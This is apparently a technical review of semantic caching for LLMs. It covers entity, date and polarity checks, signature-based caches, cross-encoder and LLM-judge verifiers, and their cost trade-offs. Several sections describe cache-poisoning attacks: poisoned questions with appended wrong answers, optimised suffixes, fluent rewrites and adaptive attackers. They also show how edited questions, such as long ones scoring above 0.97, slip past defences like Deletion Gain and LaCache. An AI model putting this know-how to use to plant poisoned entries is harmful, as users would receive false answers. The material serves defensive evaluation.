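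**Names.** Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) tested a name check by itself in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*. Their cache rejects a match if spaCy, a widely used language-processing library, finds a named entity in one question that it doesn't find in the other. The check blocked 15 of 20 pairs that had passed the cache's very loose similarity threshold of 0.40. They attribute the five failures to unusual phrasings in which spaCy found no entity, which left the check with nothing to compare (the empty-set problem).

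Only three of the 20 pairs resemble edited questions, and the check blocked all three. They are about the prices of the iPhone 16 and 16 Pro, the chief executives of OpenAI and Google, and the final scores of the Champions League and Europa League. The other 17 pairs are about unrelated subjects, such as King Oedipus's wife and the Beatle who produced *Life of Brian*. The 75% block rate therefore shows little about entity substitution, and three successes are too few to show much more.

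Aliases mainly cause checks to reject good paraphrases. A check that compares names letter by letter will treat "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" as different people. A list of aliases fixes this, but it can create false hits if it gives two things the same standard name. For example, if the list always maps "Georgia" to the American state, a question about the country can get the answer for the state.

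**Dates.** Two questions that contain "last year" can match on every part and still refer to different years. Merchant, Bhure and colleagues (2026) handle this in a cache for questions about industrial equipment, described in *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines*. Their software converts phrases such as "yesterday" into start and end dates when the question arrives, and stores those dates with the answer. Questions about the current state of a machine bypass the cache.

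However, their date parser can't convert "June 2020" into a start and end date, so the cache treats the question as though time didn't matter. Merchant and colleagues say this works correctly and only loses some of the benefit, but one of their examples suggests it can cause wrong answers. A user asked for the tonnage readings of two chillers in the first week of December 2020, and the cache returned the "% Loaded" readings of one of them for June 2020. Both dates are in the form the parser can't convert, so the date check probably never ran.

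The cache had no check on machine or sensor names either. A small model processed the two questions together and scored the match at 0.97, above the required 0.92. In a test of 80 questions, 36 got a stored answer, and the reported precision of 0.75 means nine of those matches were wrong. Merchant and colleagues found that most of the errors involved a changed machine, sensor or date.

A polarity check that looks only for "not" and "no" will miss antonyms such as "largest" and "smallest". To catch them, it needs a list of opposites, which will never be complete. It can also reject good matches, such as "Isn't the museum open on Mondays?" and "Is the museum open on Mondays?"

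A simple check on the kind of answer records whether a question asks for a person, a place, a date or a number. It would catch a change from a film's director to its running time, but not from director to composer or from chemistry to physics. Catching those requires a vocabulary of roles and fields, which is practical for one company's data but hard for a general chatbot.

### COGNI's verified cache

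COGNI, the PayPal system, benefits from covering a narrow subject. Before a question reaches the cache, the software uses a registry of more than 150 entries to replace synonyms for metrics, regions, products and periods with standard terms. It tries the longest phrases first and expands two-letter words only if they are in capitals, so it can expand "US" without changing the word "us". For a follow-up question such as "What about Germany?", it takes the metric and period from the previous question.

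The cache then checks embedding similarity, entities, the type of analysis, polarity and whether the stored answer is still fresh. Rathore and colleagues treat failure of any check as a cache miss.

The checks run from fastest to slowest, so that the cache can reject many candidates before it reaches the slower ones. The best order also depends on how often each check rejects a candidate. Suppose one check takes 1 ms and rejects 5% of candidates, while another takes 2 ms and rejects 60%. Running the faster one first takes 1 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.9 ms on average, and running it second takes 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.4 ms. In COGNI, the order matters little, since all the checks together add only about 20 ms to the time for computing the embedding.

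The test set has 200 questions, which Rathore and colleagues expanded from 50 that they wrote by hand:

| Type of question | Handwritten originals | Questions tested | Served from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 12 | 54 | 47 |
| Different entity or period | 15 | 62 | 0 |
| Different type of analysis | 10 | 36 | 0 |
| Reversed polarity | 8 | 30 | 0 |
| Edge cases | 5 | 18 | 0 |

The cache served 87% of the paraphrases and none of the 146 questions that needed a different answer. A hit took 408 ms on average, compared with 3,420 ms for a fresh answer.

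All 146 negatives passed the similarity threshold, so an embedding-only cache with the same threshold would have returned a wrong answer for each. Each of the other checks caught some negatives that the rest missed. The similarity threshold rejected all seven lost paraphrases, so the other checks rejected no valid matches on this test set. A lower threshold might recover some of those paraphrases, but on real traffic it would also send the other checks many more unrelated pairs.

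Even if the 146 questions were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2% (at 95% confidence). The questions come from only 38 originals, however, and if the versions of each original always succeed or fail together, the limit rises to about 8%.

Rathore and colleagues acknowledge that they built the test around the failures their system targets. They chose the checks after studying how questions about business data go wrong, then wrote test questions with those same faults. The result shows that the checks work on changes their designers expected, but it doesn't give a false-hit rate for ordinary traffic or for edits by an LLM told to look for gaps in the vocabulary. Rathore and colleagues also didn't run GPTCache as a baseline, so they inferred the comparison with an embedding-only cache from the similarity scores rather than measuring it.

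### Replacing the question with a signature

A cache can go further and do without similarity altogether, by converting each question into a fixed form and reusing an answer only when two forms are identical. Bindschaedler (2026), in *Semantic Caching for OLAP via LLM-Based Query Canonicalization (Extended Version)*, does this for OLAP, or online analytical processing, which produces the totals and averages on business dashboards. An LLM converts "Show total revenue by region for electronics in Q1 2024" into a signature with these parts:

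- Measure: the sum of sales amounts
- Grouping: region
- Filter: category = electronics
- Time window: from January 1, 2024 up to, but not including, April 1, 2024

The cache sorts the parts into a standard order, computes a hash (a short code that is in practice unique to that signature), and looks for an exact match. Changing "total" to "average" alters the measure, changing 2024 to 2025 alters the time window, and "excluding electronics" alters the equals sign in the filter. If the LLM parses both questions correctly, any of these edits gives a different hash, however close the wording is.

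Bindschaedler tested the cache on 1,395 queries, 450 in ordinary English and the rest in the database language SQL. The cache answered 82% of them from storage with no false hits. But every other method tested also had no false hits, including one that compared only the text of SQL queries, so these queries were too easy to show which method is safest. The English queries were controlled rewrites with unambiguous terms, and the test did not include an embedding-based cache.

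A harder test used 63 questions that Bindschaedler wrote to be ambiguous. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, produced the right signature for 28 of them, or 44.4%. It produced a valid but wrong signature for 30 and an invalid one for the other five.

| Source of ambiguity | Right signatures |
|---|---|
| Name of a metric, such as "revenue" for net or gross sales | 11 of 15 |
| Type of calculation, such as "average trips" | 6 of 9 |
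| Several measures in one question | 6 of 15 |
| Place or other grouping, such as "area" for a zone or a borough | 3 of 12 |
| Time, such as "last month" with no current date | 2 of 12 |

With signatures, errors occur in parsing the question rather than in matching it. If the LLM reads "revenue" as net sales when the user meant gross sales, the cache finds an exact match and returns a correct figure for a question the user didn't ask. Checking the signature against the database doesn't catch the error, because both columns exist. Bindschaedler therefore distinguishes between returning the result that fits the signature and returning the one the user wants, and the zero false hits refer only to the first.

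A stronger model should parse better. Claude 3.5 Haiku, another small model from 2024, got 60.3% right, and current models would probably do better. But no model can interpret "last month" without the current date, so some of these questions need more context or a follow-up question to the user.

Bindschaedler's cache can also skip a question when the LLM's confidence in its signature, scored from 0 to 1, is too low. With a minimum score of 0.5, the cache accepted 23 of the 63 questions, about 18 of them with the right signature. With 0.9, it accepted only eight, all with the right signature. Hand-written rules against common ambiguities reduced the wrong signatures from 30 to 9, but also discarded eight of the 28 right ones. Another setting lets the cache answer questions in English from existing entries without storing new entries from them, which would stop an attacker from planting entries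 through a chat window.

This approach needs a database whose columns define what users can ask about, and no set of columns covers everything people ask a chatbot. Even for business data, only 14 of the 99 query templates in one standard benchmark fit the signature format.

In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It*, Basu (2026) uses a looser key for personal assistants. The key reduces "Check email from Alice" to an action and a target, and the software stores Alice separately as a parameter. The cache reuses the steps for checking email, not the emails themselves, so a request about Bob can follow the same steps with his name filled in. Changing a name or number is then harmless if the software extracts the new value correctly. A cache that stores answers would have to include the parameters in the key, as Merchant and colleagues propose for their equipment questions.

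Parsing was the weak point here too. A small classifier trained on eight examples for each of 20 classes of real requests chose the right class 55.3% of the time, rising to 62.6% with 16 examples per class. The classes are also so broad that finding a recipe and getting directions both count as a web search. This is enough to select a tool but far too coarse for reusing an answer.

### Deletion Gain and the Answer Check

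Zhang and colleagues, in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, compare parts of a question without classifying its words as names, numbers or categories. They assume that every poisoned entry, like those in the attacks they study, combines a rewrite of the victim's question with added content that steers the LLM. Deleting the added content should therefore bring the stored question closer to the victim's.

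Their defence cuts the stored question into four roughly equal segments and, separately, into two-word segments. For each division, it keeps every unbroken run of segments except the whole question. If D(k) is the resulting set of shortened questions, the Deletion Gain is

DG(k, q) = max cos(E(s), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q))

where the maximum is over every s in D(k). For a paraphrase, deleting words usually removes some of the shared meaning, so the gain is close to zero or negative.

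The poisoned question "What date did Samuel Blackwell die, 1945?" has a similarity of 0.974 to a user's question about when Blackwell died. Deleting "1945" raises the similarity to 0.996. This gain of about 0.022 is far above that test's threshold of 0.0026.

A harmless phrase can also produce a gain. One user had started a question about the longest English word with "Please tell me", and deleting those words raised the similarity by 0.048. The Answer Check is meant to rescue such entries by testing whether the deleted text affected the stored answer y. If s* is the shortened question with the highest similarity and d* is the text deleted to make it, the check uses two measures:

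ADL = cos(E(k), E(y)) − cos(E(s*), E(y))

Echo = |(W(d*) ∩ W(y)) \ W(q)|

ADL, or answer deletion loss, is the drop in similarity to the answer after the deletion. Echo is the number of words that appear in both the deleted text and the answer but not in the user's question. W is the set of distinct words in a text, excluding common ones such as "the" and "for". The cache rejects the match if DG exceeds its threshold and either ADL exceeds its own threshold or Echo is at least 1. In the Blackwell case, the answer repeats "1945", so Echo is 1 and the cache rejects the match. The dictionary answer contains none of the words in "Please tell me", and its ADL is negative, so the cache can reuse it.

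Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on about 2,400 poisoned entries, with thresholds set to reject about 5% of harmless hits:

| Attack | Entries blocked | Attack success without the defence | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent rewrites | 82.0% | 30.0% | 0.6% |
| Appended wrong answers | 95.6% | 80.2% | 2.6% |
| Optimised suffixes | 98.2% | 91.6% | 1.4% |

The defence computes the embeddings of the shortened questions when it adds an entry to the cache. A lookup therefore needs no extra model call and takes 0.02 to 0.11 ms longer, whereas an LLM judge took 4.4 seconds. The defence needs an extra 11 to 104 kB of storage per entry.

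The block rate for the three forms of fluent rewrite fell as the added content became harder to separate from the question. It was 92.9% when the attacker put the content at the end, 83.1% when an LLM blended it in, and 69.9% when the LLM fused everything into a single clause. Fusing also weakened the attack, and the fused questions succeeded only 17.3% of the time without any defence.

### Attackers who know the defence

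Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt to the defence. Scattering the added content through the question reduced the block rate to 64.5%, but the attack then failed even against an undefended cache. In a harder test, the attacker knew the defence's thresholds and how it split questions, and saw the Deletion Gain of each attempt. The defence blocked every matching candidate for only 33% of the 200 targets. But most of the candidates that passed no longer produced the wrong answer, so the attack's success rate fell from 26.2% without the defence to 2.5% with it.

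This attacker had only two rounds. The share of matching candidates that both passed and produced the wrong answer rose from about 0.1% in the first to 0.4% in the second, so a longer search might do better. The strongest attacker also knew the victim's exact wording and used the embedding model's gradients to adjust a suffix. It succeeded on 58.7% of targets without the defence and 8.7% with it.

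### The chemistry and physics questions by hand

None of these attack classes consists of pure substitutions, in which one word replaces another and the attacker adds nothing. The Nobel questions show why the results don't carry over to them. Suppose the cache holds "Who received the 2022 Nobel Prize for physics?" and a user asks the same question about chemistry. Each has eight words. As in the ten-word example, let different words be at right angles, except that "physics" and "chemistry" have a similarity of 0.6. The full questions then score

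cos = (7 + 0.6)/8 = 0.95

Both ways of cutting the stored question give the segments "Who received", "the 2022", "Nobel Prize" and "for physics". The best shortened version drops the last segment and leaves six words, all of which are in the user's question:

cos = 6/√(6 × 8) = 0.87

The Deletion Gain is 0.87 − 0.95, or −0.08. The cache accepts the match, and the user gets the names of the physicists.

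Finer cuts wouldn't help in this case, because deleting "physics" alone gives 7/√(7 × 8), or 0.94, which is still below 0.95. "Physics" is the wrong word, but it is close enough to "chemistry" that keeping it gives a better match with the stored question than deleting it. In this model, two-word cuts would miss even a completely unrelated replacement. For a question of n words, deleting a two-word segment that contains the replacement gives a similarity of √(1 − 2/n), which is always lower than the full question's score of at least 1 − 1/n.

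The Answer Check could have caught the error. If the stored answer begins "The 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics went to", the word "physics" appears in both the deleted text and the answer but not in the user's question, so Echo is 1. But the cache rejects a match only when Deletion Gain also exceeds its threshold, and dropping that condition would cause too many false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues applied Echo to whole stored questions, it was at least 1 for 64.3% of harmless entries in one dataset, because answers often repeat words from their questions.

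Deletion Gain can detect some edits that add a word. If the cache holds "Where is your shop safe?" and a user asks "Where is your shop?", deleting "safe" gives a perfect match. It can't detect the edit if the two questions are swapped, because it never deletes words from the user's question. It also misses the added "no" when the cache holds "Which planets have no moons?" and a user asks "Which planets have moons?" It shortens the cached question only to unbroken runs of words, so it can't drop "no" and keep the words on both sides.

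A replay of real prompts also suggests that the defence misses most ordinary mismatches. Among web searches, 14.2% of the cache's hits were valid. The defence rejected 5.0% of those valid hits and 3.5% of all hits. The share of invalid hits that it rejected must then be about

(3.5% − 14.2% × 5.0%)/85.8% = 3.3%

The same calculation gives about 35% for the LMArena prompts and 9% for the classification tasks. The benchmarks label some hits invalid even though their answers were reusable, so these shares are imprecise. On web searches, though, the defence was no more likely to reject a hit labelled invalid than one labelled valid.

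## Defences that read both questions or check the answer

Deletion Gain still compares embeddings, so it can miss a question in which one word replaces another. A *cross-encoder*, a model that processes two texts together and scores their relation, can compare the two words directly. Other defences ask an LLM whether the stored answer can be reused, or generate the start of a new answer and compare it with the stored one. All these checks take longer than comparing two vectors, so an operator has to decide when they are worth the extra time.

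### How a cross-encoder compares two questions

The software joins the two questions into one text, with a separator between them. Each layer of the model then adjusts every token's vector using the tokens of both questions, so the vector for "physics" can reflect that the other question has "chemistry" in the same place. A final step turns the result into one score. The two Nobel questions differ in only one of their eight words, and training can teach the model to base the score on that difference.

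An embedding model encodes the stored question before the new question is known, so its single vector must keep every detail that might matter later, such as the year and the prize field. A cross-encoder reads both questions together and only needs to find the difference between them.

However, a cross-encoder can't score a pair until the new question arrives. Xin and Abouelseoud measured a median of 17.5 ms per pair for a small cross-encoder, so comparing a new question with 100,000 stored ones would take about 29 minutes. Caches therefore use embeddings to find one or a few candidates and a cross-encoder to check them, a combination that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024.

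### Entailment and its direction

Some cross-encoders classify *entailment*, or whether one statement follows from another. For an ordered pair of texts, the model gives three probabilities that add up to 1: that the first entails the second, that it contradicts the second, and that it does neither.

The order matters most when one text leaves out a word or phrase that the other includes, because the fuller text entails the shorter one but not the reverse. Cosine similarity can't represent this difference because it is the same in both directions.

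Entailment models learn mainly from statements, so applying them to questions requires defining when one question entails another. One option is that a stored question entails a new one if every full answer to the stored question also answers the new one. For example, "When and where was the 2022 Super Bowl played?" entails "Where was the 2022 Super Bowl played?", so the cache can safely reuse the first question's answer for the second. If the shorter question were the stored one, a user asking the longer question would get a place but no date.

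By this definition, a cache would need to check only whether the stored question entails the new one. Zhang and colleagues instead ran an entailment model in both directions and used the lower of the two probabilities. If the stored question entails the new one with probability 0.95 but the reverse has a probability of 0.30, the pair scores 0.30 and the cache will probably reject it. Checking both directions makes sense against the attacks they study, because a poisoned question contains a rewrite of the victim's question plus something extra, so it may well entail the victim's question. The two-way test also rejects some reusable answers, such as the Super Bowl one, and each of these rejections requires an LLM call.

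### The MeTMaP baselines of 2024

Wang and colleagues tested several models that process sentences in pairs on their MeTMaP triplets. The best, a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa language model trained on entailment, ranked the paraphrase above the edited sentence 89% of the time. A model trained to recognise duplicate Quora questions reached 78%, and no vector-matching configuration exceeded 42%.

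The 89% may be close to the highest possible score on this test, since human annotators chose the paraphrase in only 93.6% of the triplets they checked.

However, processing both sentences is not enough by itself. QuestEval, which compares texts by generating and answering questions about them, scored 56%, only slightly better than guessing. The other entailment-based methods scored between 65% and 82%, depending on the model and the order of the sentences.

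Word deletion showed the effect of order most clearly. Entailment models that received the full sentence first tended to give the shortened version a high score, since it follows from the full one. They tended to give low scores when the order was reversed. The Quora model didn't have this problem because it rates similarity regardless of order.

These models are several years old, and the test used statements in a forced choice between two candidates. The test shows that a model that processes the pair has the information needed to reject an edited sentence. A cache has a harder task because it must accept or reject a single candidate.

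### Checking a match before reusing it

Xin and Abouelseoud tested that task in a study they revised in November 2026. Their cache handles a new question according to its similarity s to the closest stored question:

- If s is at least 0.97, the cache returns the stored answer without a check.
- If s is between a lower limit and 0.97, a verifier decides whether to reuse the answer.
- If s is below the lower limit, the LLM writes a new answer.

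They varied the lower limit from 0.80 to 0.95. The verifier was a small cross-encoder already trained to match web searches with relevant passages. It scores the new question against the stored *answer*, so the answer's wording matters. If the answer begins "The 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics went to", the model can detect the mismatch with a question about chemistry. If the answer is only three names, the model must have learned who those people are to detect it.

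The table shows, in percentage points, the largest gain in hit rate over a plain similarity threshold with the same error rate. The perfect verifier is simulated using the benchmark's labels. For the real verifiers, Xin and Abouelseoud chose the cut-off score on the first half of the uncertain matches and measured the result on the second half.

| Benchmark | Perfect verifier | Off-the-shelf cross-encoder | Cross-encoder trained on the same traffic |
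|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena prompts | +20.6 | +3.1 | +6.9 |
| Web searches | +27.9 | −0.01 | +2.3 |
| Quora questions | +11.3 | −0.02 | +0.9 |

The off-the-shelf cross-encoder helped on LMArena, but on web searches it was worse than the plain threshold at five of six settings. Of the uncertain matches it ranked in the top 5%, 67.5% were valid, compared with 73.2% when the same matches were ranked by cosine similarity. A cross-encoder has more information available than cosine similarity, but uses it poorly on text unlike its training data.

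Doubling the number of layers or switching to a model with broader training changed the AUC by less than 0.03 in either direction. AUC is the chance that a random valid match scores higher than a random invalid one. When Xin and Abouelseoud trained the original small model on earlier matches from the same traffic, its AUC on LMArena went up by 0.16, to 0.88. On web searches it reached 0.71, compared with 0.60 before training. The trained models beat the plain threshold at all 18 settings tested.

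That training needs labels, which in practice would come from audits or user feedback. In the experiments, training still helped when up to about 30% of the labels were wrong, but at 40% it made the model worse than the untrained one. On web searches, training didn't help until the model had seen about 1,000 examples.

Training also failed on the Comcast data, a set of real customer-support messages, where the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.68. Xin and Abouelseoud attribute the drop to a rise in the share of reusable matches between the training and test periods. But a change in that share alone can't lower a fixed model's AUC, so the kinds of matches must have changed too. The training set also contained only about 26 reusable matches (1.0% of 2,579), which is very few to learn from.

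### Edits too similar for the verifier to see

The rule that returns cached answers without a check at scores of 0.97 and above is vulnerable to longer edited questions. In the simplified model from the ten-word example, replacing one word in a question of n words with another of 0.6 similarity gives a score of 1 − 0.4/n. The eight-word Nobel question scores 0.95 and goes to the verifier. An edited question of 14 words or more scores above 0.97, so the cache returns the wrong answer.

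Skipping the check is reasonable for ordinary traffic, where most of the supposed errors above 0.97 were labelling mistakes. When Xin and Abouelseoud raised the limit to 0.99, the untrained verifier rejected good matches and the hit rate fell. An operator who expects edited questions would have to accept the lower hit rate or use a better verifier, because an attacker would aim for the matches that skip the check.

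A verifier can also recover the right answer when an edited question ranks above it. If the cache holds both the physics question and a loosely worded chemistry paraphrase, a new chemistry question may match physics best. A cache that checks only the closest match would reject the physics answer and call the LLM. Among uncertain requests whose closest match was wrong, 12% on LMArena and 19% in web searches had a valid match among the next four. Checking the second-closest match raised the hit rate by an average of 0.6–0.8 percentage points on LMArena, with no significant rise in errors. On web searches, it raised errors significantly at about half of the settings, because a weak verifier that rejected the first match could still accept a wrong second one.

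### LLM judges

An LLM can act as the verifier when given the stored question and the new one and asked whether the stored answer can be reused. Zhang and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with DeepSeek-v4-flash. They queried it ten times about each match and used the share of "unsafe" responses as the score. They also tested a smaller verifier, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, along with the two-way entailment check and LaCache, a defence that compares answers. The table shows the share of poisoned entries each method blocked when set to reject about 5% of harmless hits.

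| Method | Fluent rewrites | Appended wrong answers | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek judge, ten votes | 72.3% | 69.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B judge | 41.4% | 23.7% | 100% |
| Two-way entailment | 68.5% | 67.5% | 87.8% |
| LaCache | 39.3% | 36.8% | 100% |

The DeepSeek judge took 4.4 seconds per hit, longer than many LLMs need to answer the question. The Qwen3-8B judge took 47 ms on a graphics card but missed most of the fluent attacks. A small entailment model did nearly as well as the DeepSeek judge on those attacks, so how a model is trained for the comparison seems to matter more than its size.

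The 69.5% is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0% to 81.4%. Ten votes give only eleven possible scores, and some harmless matches got ten unsafe votes. If more than 5% of harmless matches do, even a cut-off of ten votes exceeds the 5% limit, so the judge can't block anything. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the limit to 2%, no cut-off met it, and the judge blocked none of the fluent attacks.

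Showing the judge the stored answer as well made it perform worse. DeepSeek then unanimously flagged 30.1% of the harmless entries in one dataset, and its block rate at the 5% limit fell to zero. Some of those answers may have been wrong for their own questions, in which case flagging them was correct, although the test counted it as a false alarm.

All of these attacks add content to a question, and none is purely one of the four edits. The judge's prompt was also written for these attacks, as its example of an unsafe entry is a question followed by an instruction to reply with a certain date. The chemistry and physics pair might be easier to judge, since both questions are plain and clearly request different things, but a judge might also accept the pair because neither question contains anything suspicious. The block rates are therefore weak evidence of how many edited questions a judge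 would catch. A fair test would need a prompt that instructs the judge to check whether both questions have the same answer.

### Comparing the start of two answers

*LaCache* describes a defence that checks the answer. When a new question matches a stored one, an LLM generates the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer. The cache embeds these tokens and compares them with the first 20 tokens of the stored answer. If the similarity is at least 0.70, the cache returns the stored answer. Otherwise, the LLM writes a full answer and can reuse some of the tokens it already has.

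The reasoning is that an attacker controls the stored question but has much less control over the LLM's answer. A basic version took 108.5 ms per question. Having a smaller model write the 20 tokens reduced this to 68.6 ms, and a still smaller one to 50.0 ms. Depending on the hit rate and answer length, the cache kept an estimated 73–97% of the savings of an undefended cache.

In its main comparison with other defences, LaCache let through between 0% and 14% of the attacks that had made the LLM give a malicious answer, and kept 93% of harmless hits. When the attacker told the LLM to write the standard answer first, so that the false statement came after the 20 tokens, up to 50.7% got through, though the false statement then often contradicted the correct answer before it. Zhang and colleagues measured block rates below 40% on fluent attacks that don't use this trick, probably because those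 attacks mostly plant a wrong fact in an otherwise ordinary sentence, while the attacks in *LaCache* often replace the answer with something quite unlike it, such as an advertisement or a refusal.

Edited questions also produce answers that look alike. "The 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to" and "The 2022 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded to" differ in one word, and a 20-token limit may cut the answers off before they name all the winners. The answers are compared using embeddings, so this check has the same weakness as the original similarity check.

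In two examples from *LaCache*, the cache would return a wrong answer because its similarity to the right one is above the threshold of 0.70. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" scores 0.824 against the start of the right answer, and a boiling point of 80 °C for water scores 0.827. A threshold of 0.83 would catch both, but it would also reject more than a tenth of harmless paraphrases, since 10% of those score below 0.734. *LaCache* acknowledges that its guarantee doesn't cover subtle misinformation and argues that such attacks have limited value to an attacker. But with edited questions, the wrong answer usually differs from the right one by only a small factual detail.

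An operator could have the LLM produce only the short answer, such as a name or a year, and compare it exactly. This would distinguish Canberra from Sydney, but the model has to know the fact, and the method wouldn't work for long explanations.

An LLM can also adapt the stored answer to the new question. Xin and Abouelseoud tried this on matches that their verifier had rejected, and a second LLM step judged 22–61% of the rewritten answers wrong. The true share is probably lower, because some sound rewrites were marked wrong for differing slightly from a reference answer. Changing an answer about chemistry winners into one about physics winners requires information about who won in physics, and a model that has it could answer the question directly.

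### Does the verifier share the blind spot?

A verifier is only useful if it notices the differences that embeddings miss. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, give some reason to doubt that it will. They paired questions with negated versions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", and put each version to the model separately. For the questions a model had answered correctly, they counted how often negation changed its answer.

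The models should have changed their answer every time, but the rate at which they did so ranged from 28.9% for Llama 3.1-8B to 62.6% for Gemma 3-27B. Two recent commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, changed their answers 48.0% and 60.3% of the time. In the remaining cases, the models repeated their original answer, such as "Madrid", and they did this more often when they had been confident of it.

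These rates don't show how often an LLM judge would miss a negation. A judge is given both versions of the question, so the added "not" is easier to detect than when the question appears alone. Few people would ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model might answer as if the "not" were a mistake. "Which planets have no moons?" is a more natural question and may be easier to answer.

The result applies more directly to LaCache, which has the LLM answer the new question without seeing the old one. If the LLM answers "Madrid" to both questions, the answers match and the cache returns a wrong answer. The cache adds no error, because the user would have got "Madrid" from the LLM anyway. Comparing answers can therefore make a cache at most about as reliable as the model that writes the fresh answer.

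Training can reduce this weakness. Yoon and colleagues traced it to a mechanism that suppresses the original answer, often too weakly, and promotes a favoured alternative. They trained Gemma 3-12B to make larger changes when it was more confident in its original answer. The rate of changed answers then rose from 58% to 97% on test questions from the training dataset, and from 47% to 85% on five other datasets.

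The clearest warning about names and numbers comes from Merchant and colleagues' equipment cache, where a cross-encoder gave a score of 0.97 to two questions about different machines, sensors and months. Xin and Abouelseoud likewise found that scores for valid and invalid Quora matches overlapped heavily, partly because of near-identical names such as those of the two presidents Bush.

They also found that the verifier was weaker on swapped roles. When they rejected every pair with different main verbs, which removed many of the easy cases, its AUC on the remaining LMArena pairs fell from 0.86 to 0.77. They attribute the drop to pairs such as converting audio to video and video to audio, which have the same verb. Cross-encoders have some of the same difficulties as embeddings, although training on the right examples can reduce them.

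### When verification is worth its cost

Whether a verifier saves time depends on how often its candidates are valid and how often it makes mistakes. Let c be the share of requests that have a candidate in the cache, and v the share of those candidates that are valid. The verifier wrongly rejects a share r of the valid candidates and wrongly accepts a share a of the invalid ones. It takes time t, and the LLM takes time T. The share of requests that the cache answers is then

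S = c[v(1 − r) + (1 − v)a]

and the average time per request, ignoring the embedding lookup, is

ct + (1 − S)T

Suppose that half of all requests have a candidate, 80% of the candidates are valid, and the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of the valid candidates and wrongly accepts 10% of the invalid ones. The LLM takes 3 seconds. The cache then answers 37% of requests. The next table uses measured times but assumes the same error rates for every verifier, so it compares only their speed. It also assumes that the LLM is always right.

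| Method | Time per check | Average time per request | Requests answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM every time | None | 3,000 ms | 0% |
| Similarity threshold only | None | 1,500 ms | 10% |
| Cross-encoder | 33 ms | 1,907 ms | 1% |
| LaCache, basic version | 108.5 ms | 1,944 ms | 1% |
| DeepSeek judge, ten votes | 4,440 ms | 4,110 ms | 1% |

Xin and Abouelseoud measured the 33 ms for a full request to their verification server. In their own cache, only some requests needed a check, so the average delay was 9–19 ms per request. In this example, the cross-encoder adds 16.5 ms per request, while the extra LLM calls caused by wrongly rejecting valid answers add 120 ms. A more accurate verifier would therefore save more time than a faster one.

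Verification takes less time than calling the LLM every time if

t < T[v(1 − r) + (1 − v)a]

The share of requests with a candidate, c, cancels out, so a higher hit rate makes the gain or loss larger but doesn't turn one into the other. With these numbers, the limit is 0.74 × 3,000, or 2,220 ms. The DeepSeek judge would save time only if the LLM took more than 6 seconds to answer. The same formula works with money in place of time, so a slow judge could still be worthwhile if its calls were much cheaper than a full answer.

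This condition has an obvious flaw, since wrongly accepting a bad answer also saves an LLM call and so counts as a benefit. To correct this, let W be the cost of one wrong answer, measured in waiting time. Verification is worthwhile if

W < (T[v(1 − r) + (1 − v)a] − t) / ((1 − v)a)

For the cross-encoder in the example, the limit is about 109 seconds, or 36 LLM calls. An operator who thinks a wrong answer does more harm than that should call the LLM every time. A wrong answer may do less harm than that on a recipe site, but it does far more when the user is seeking medical advice.

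Measured error rates can be much higher than 10%. On web searches, between 21% and 50% of the uncertain matches that the off-the-shelf cross-encoder accepted were wrong according to the benchmark. If a share f of accepted answers is wrong, the limit is roughly T/f, which is about five LLM calls at the 21% rate and two at the 50% rate. Some of the answers counted as wrong were reusable, so the real limits are somewhat higher.

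Edited questions lower the limit by making more candidates invalid. If only 20% of candidates are valid and the verifier's error rates stay at 10%, the limit falls from 36 LLM calls to about three. Halving the verifier's running time would barely change this, but halving its rate of wrong acceptances would raise the limit to about five.
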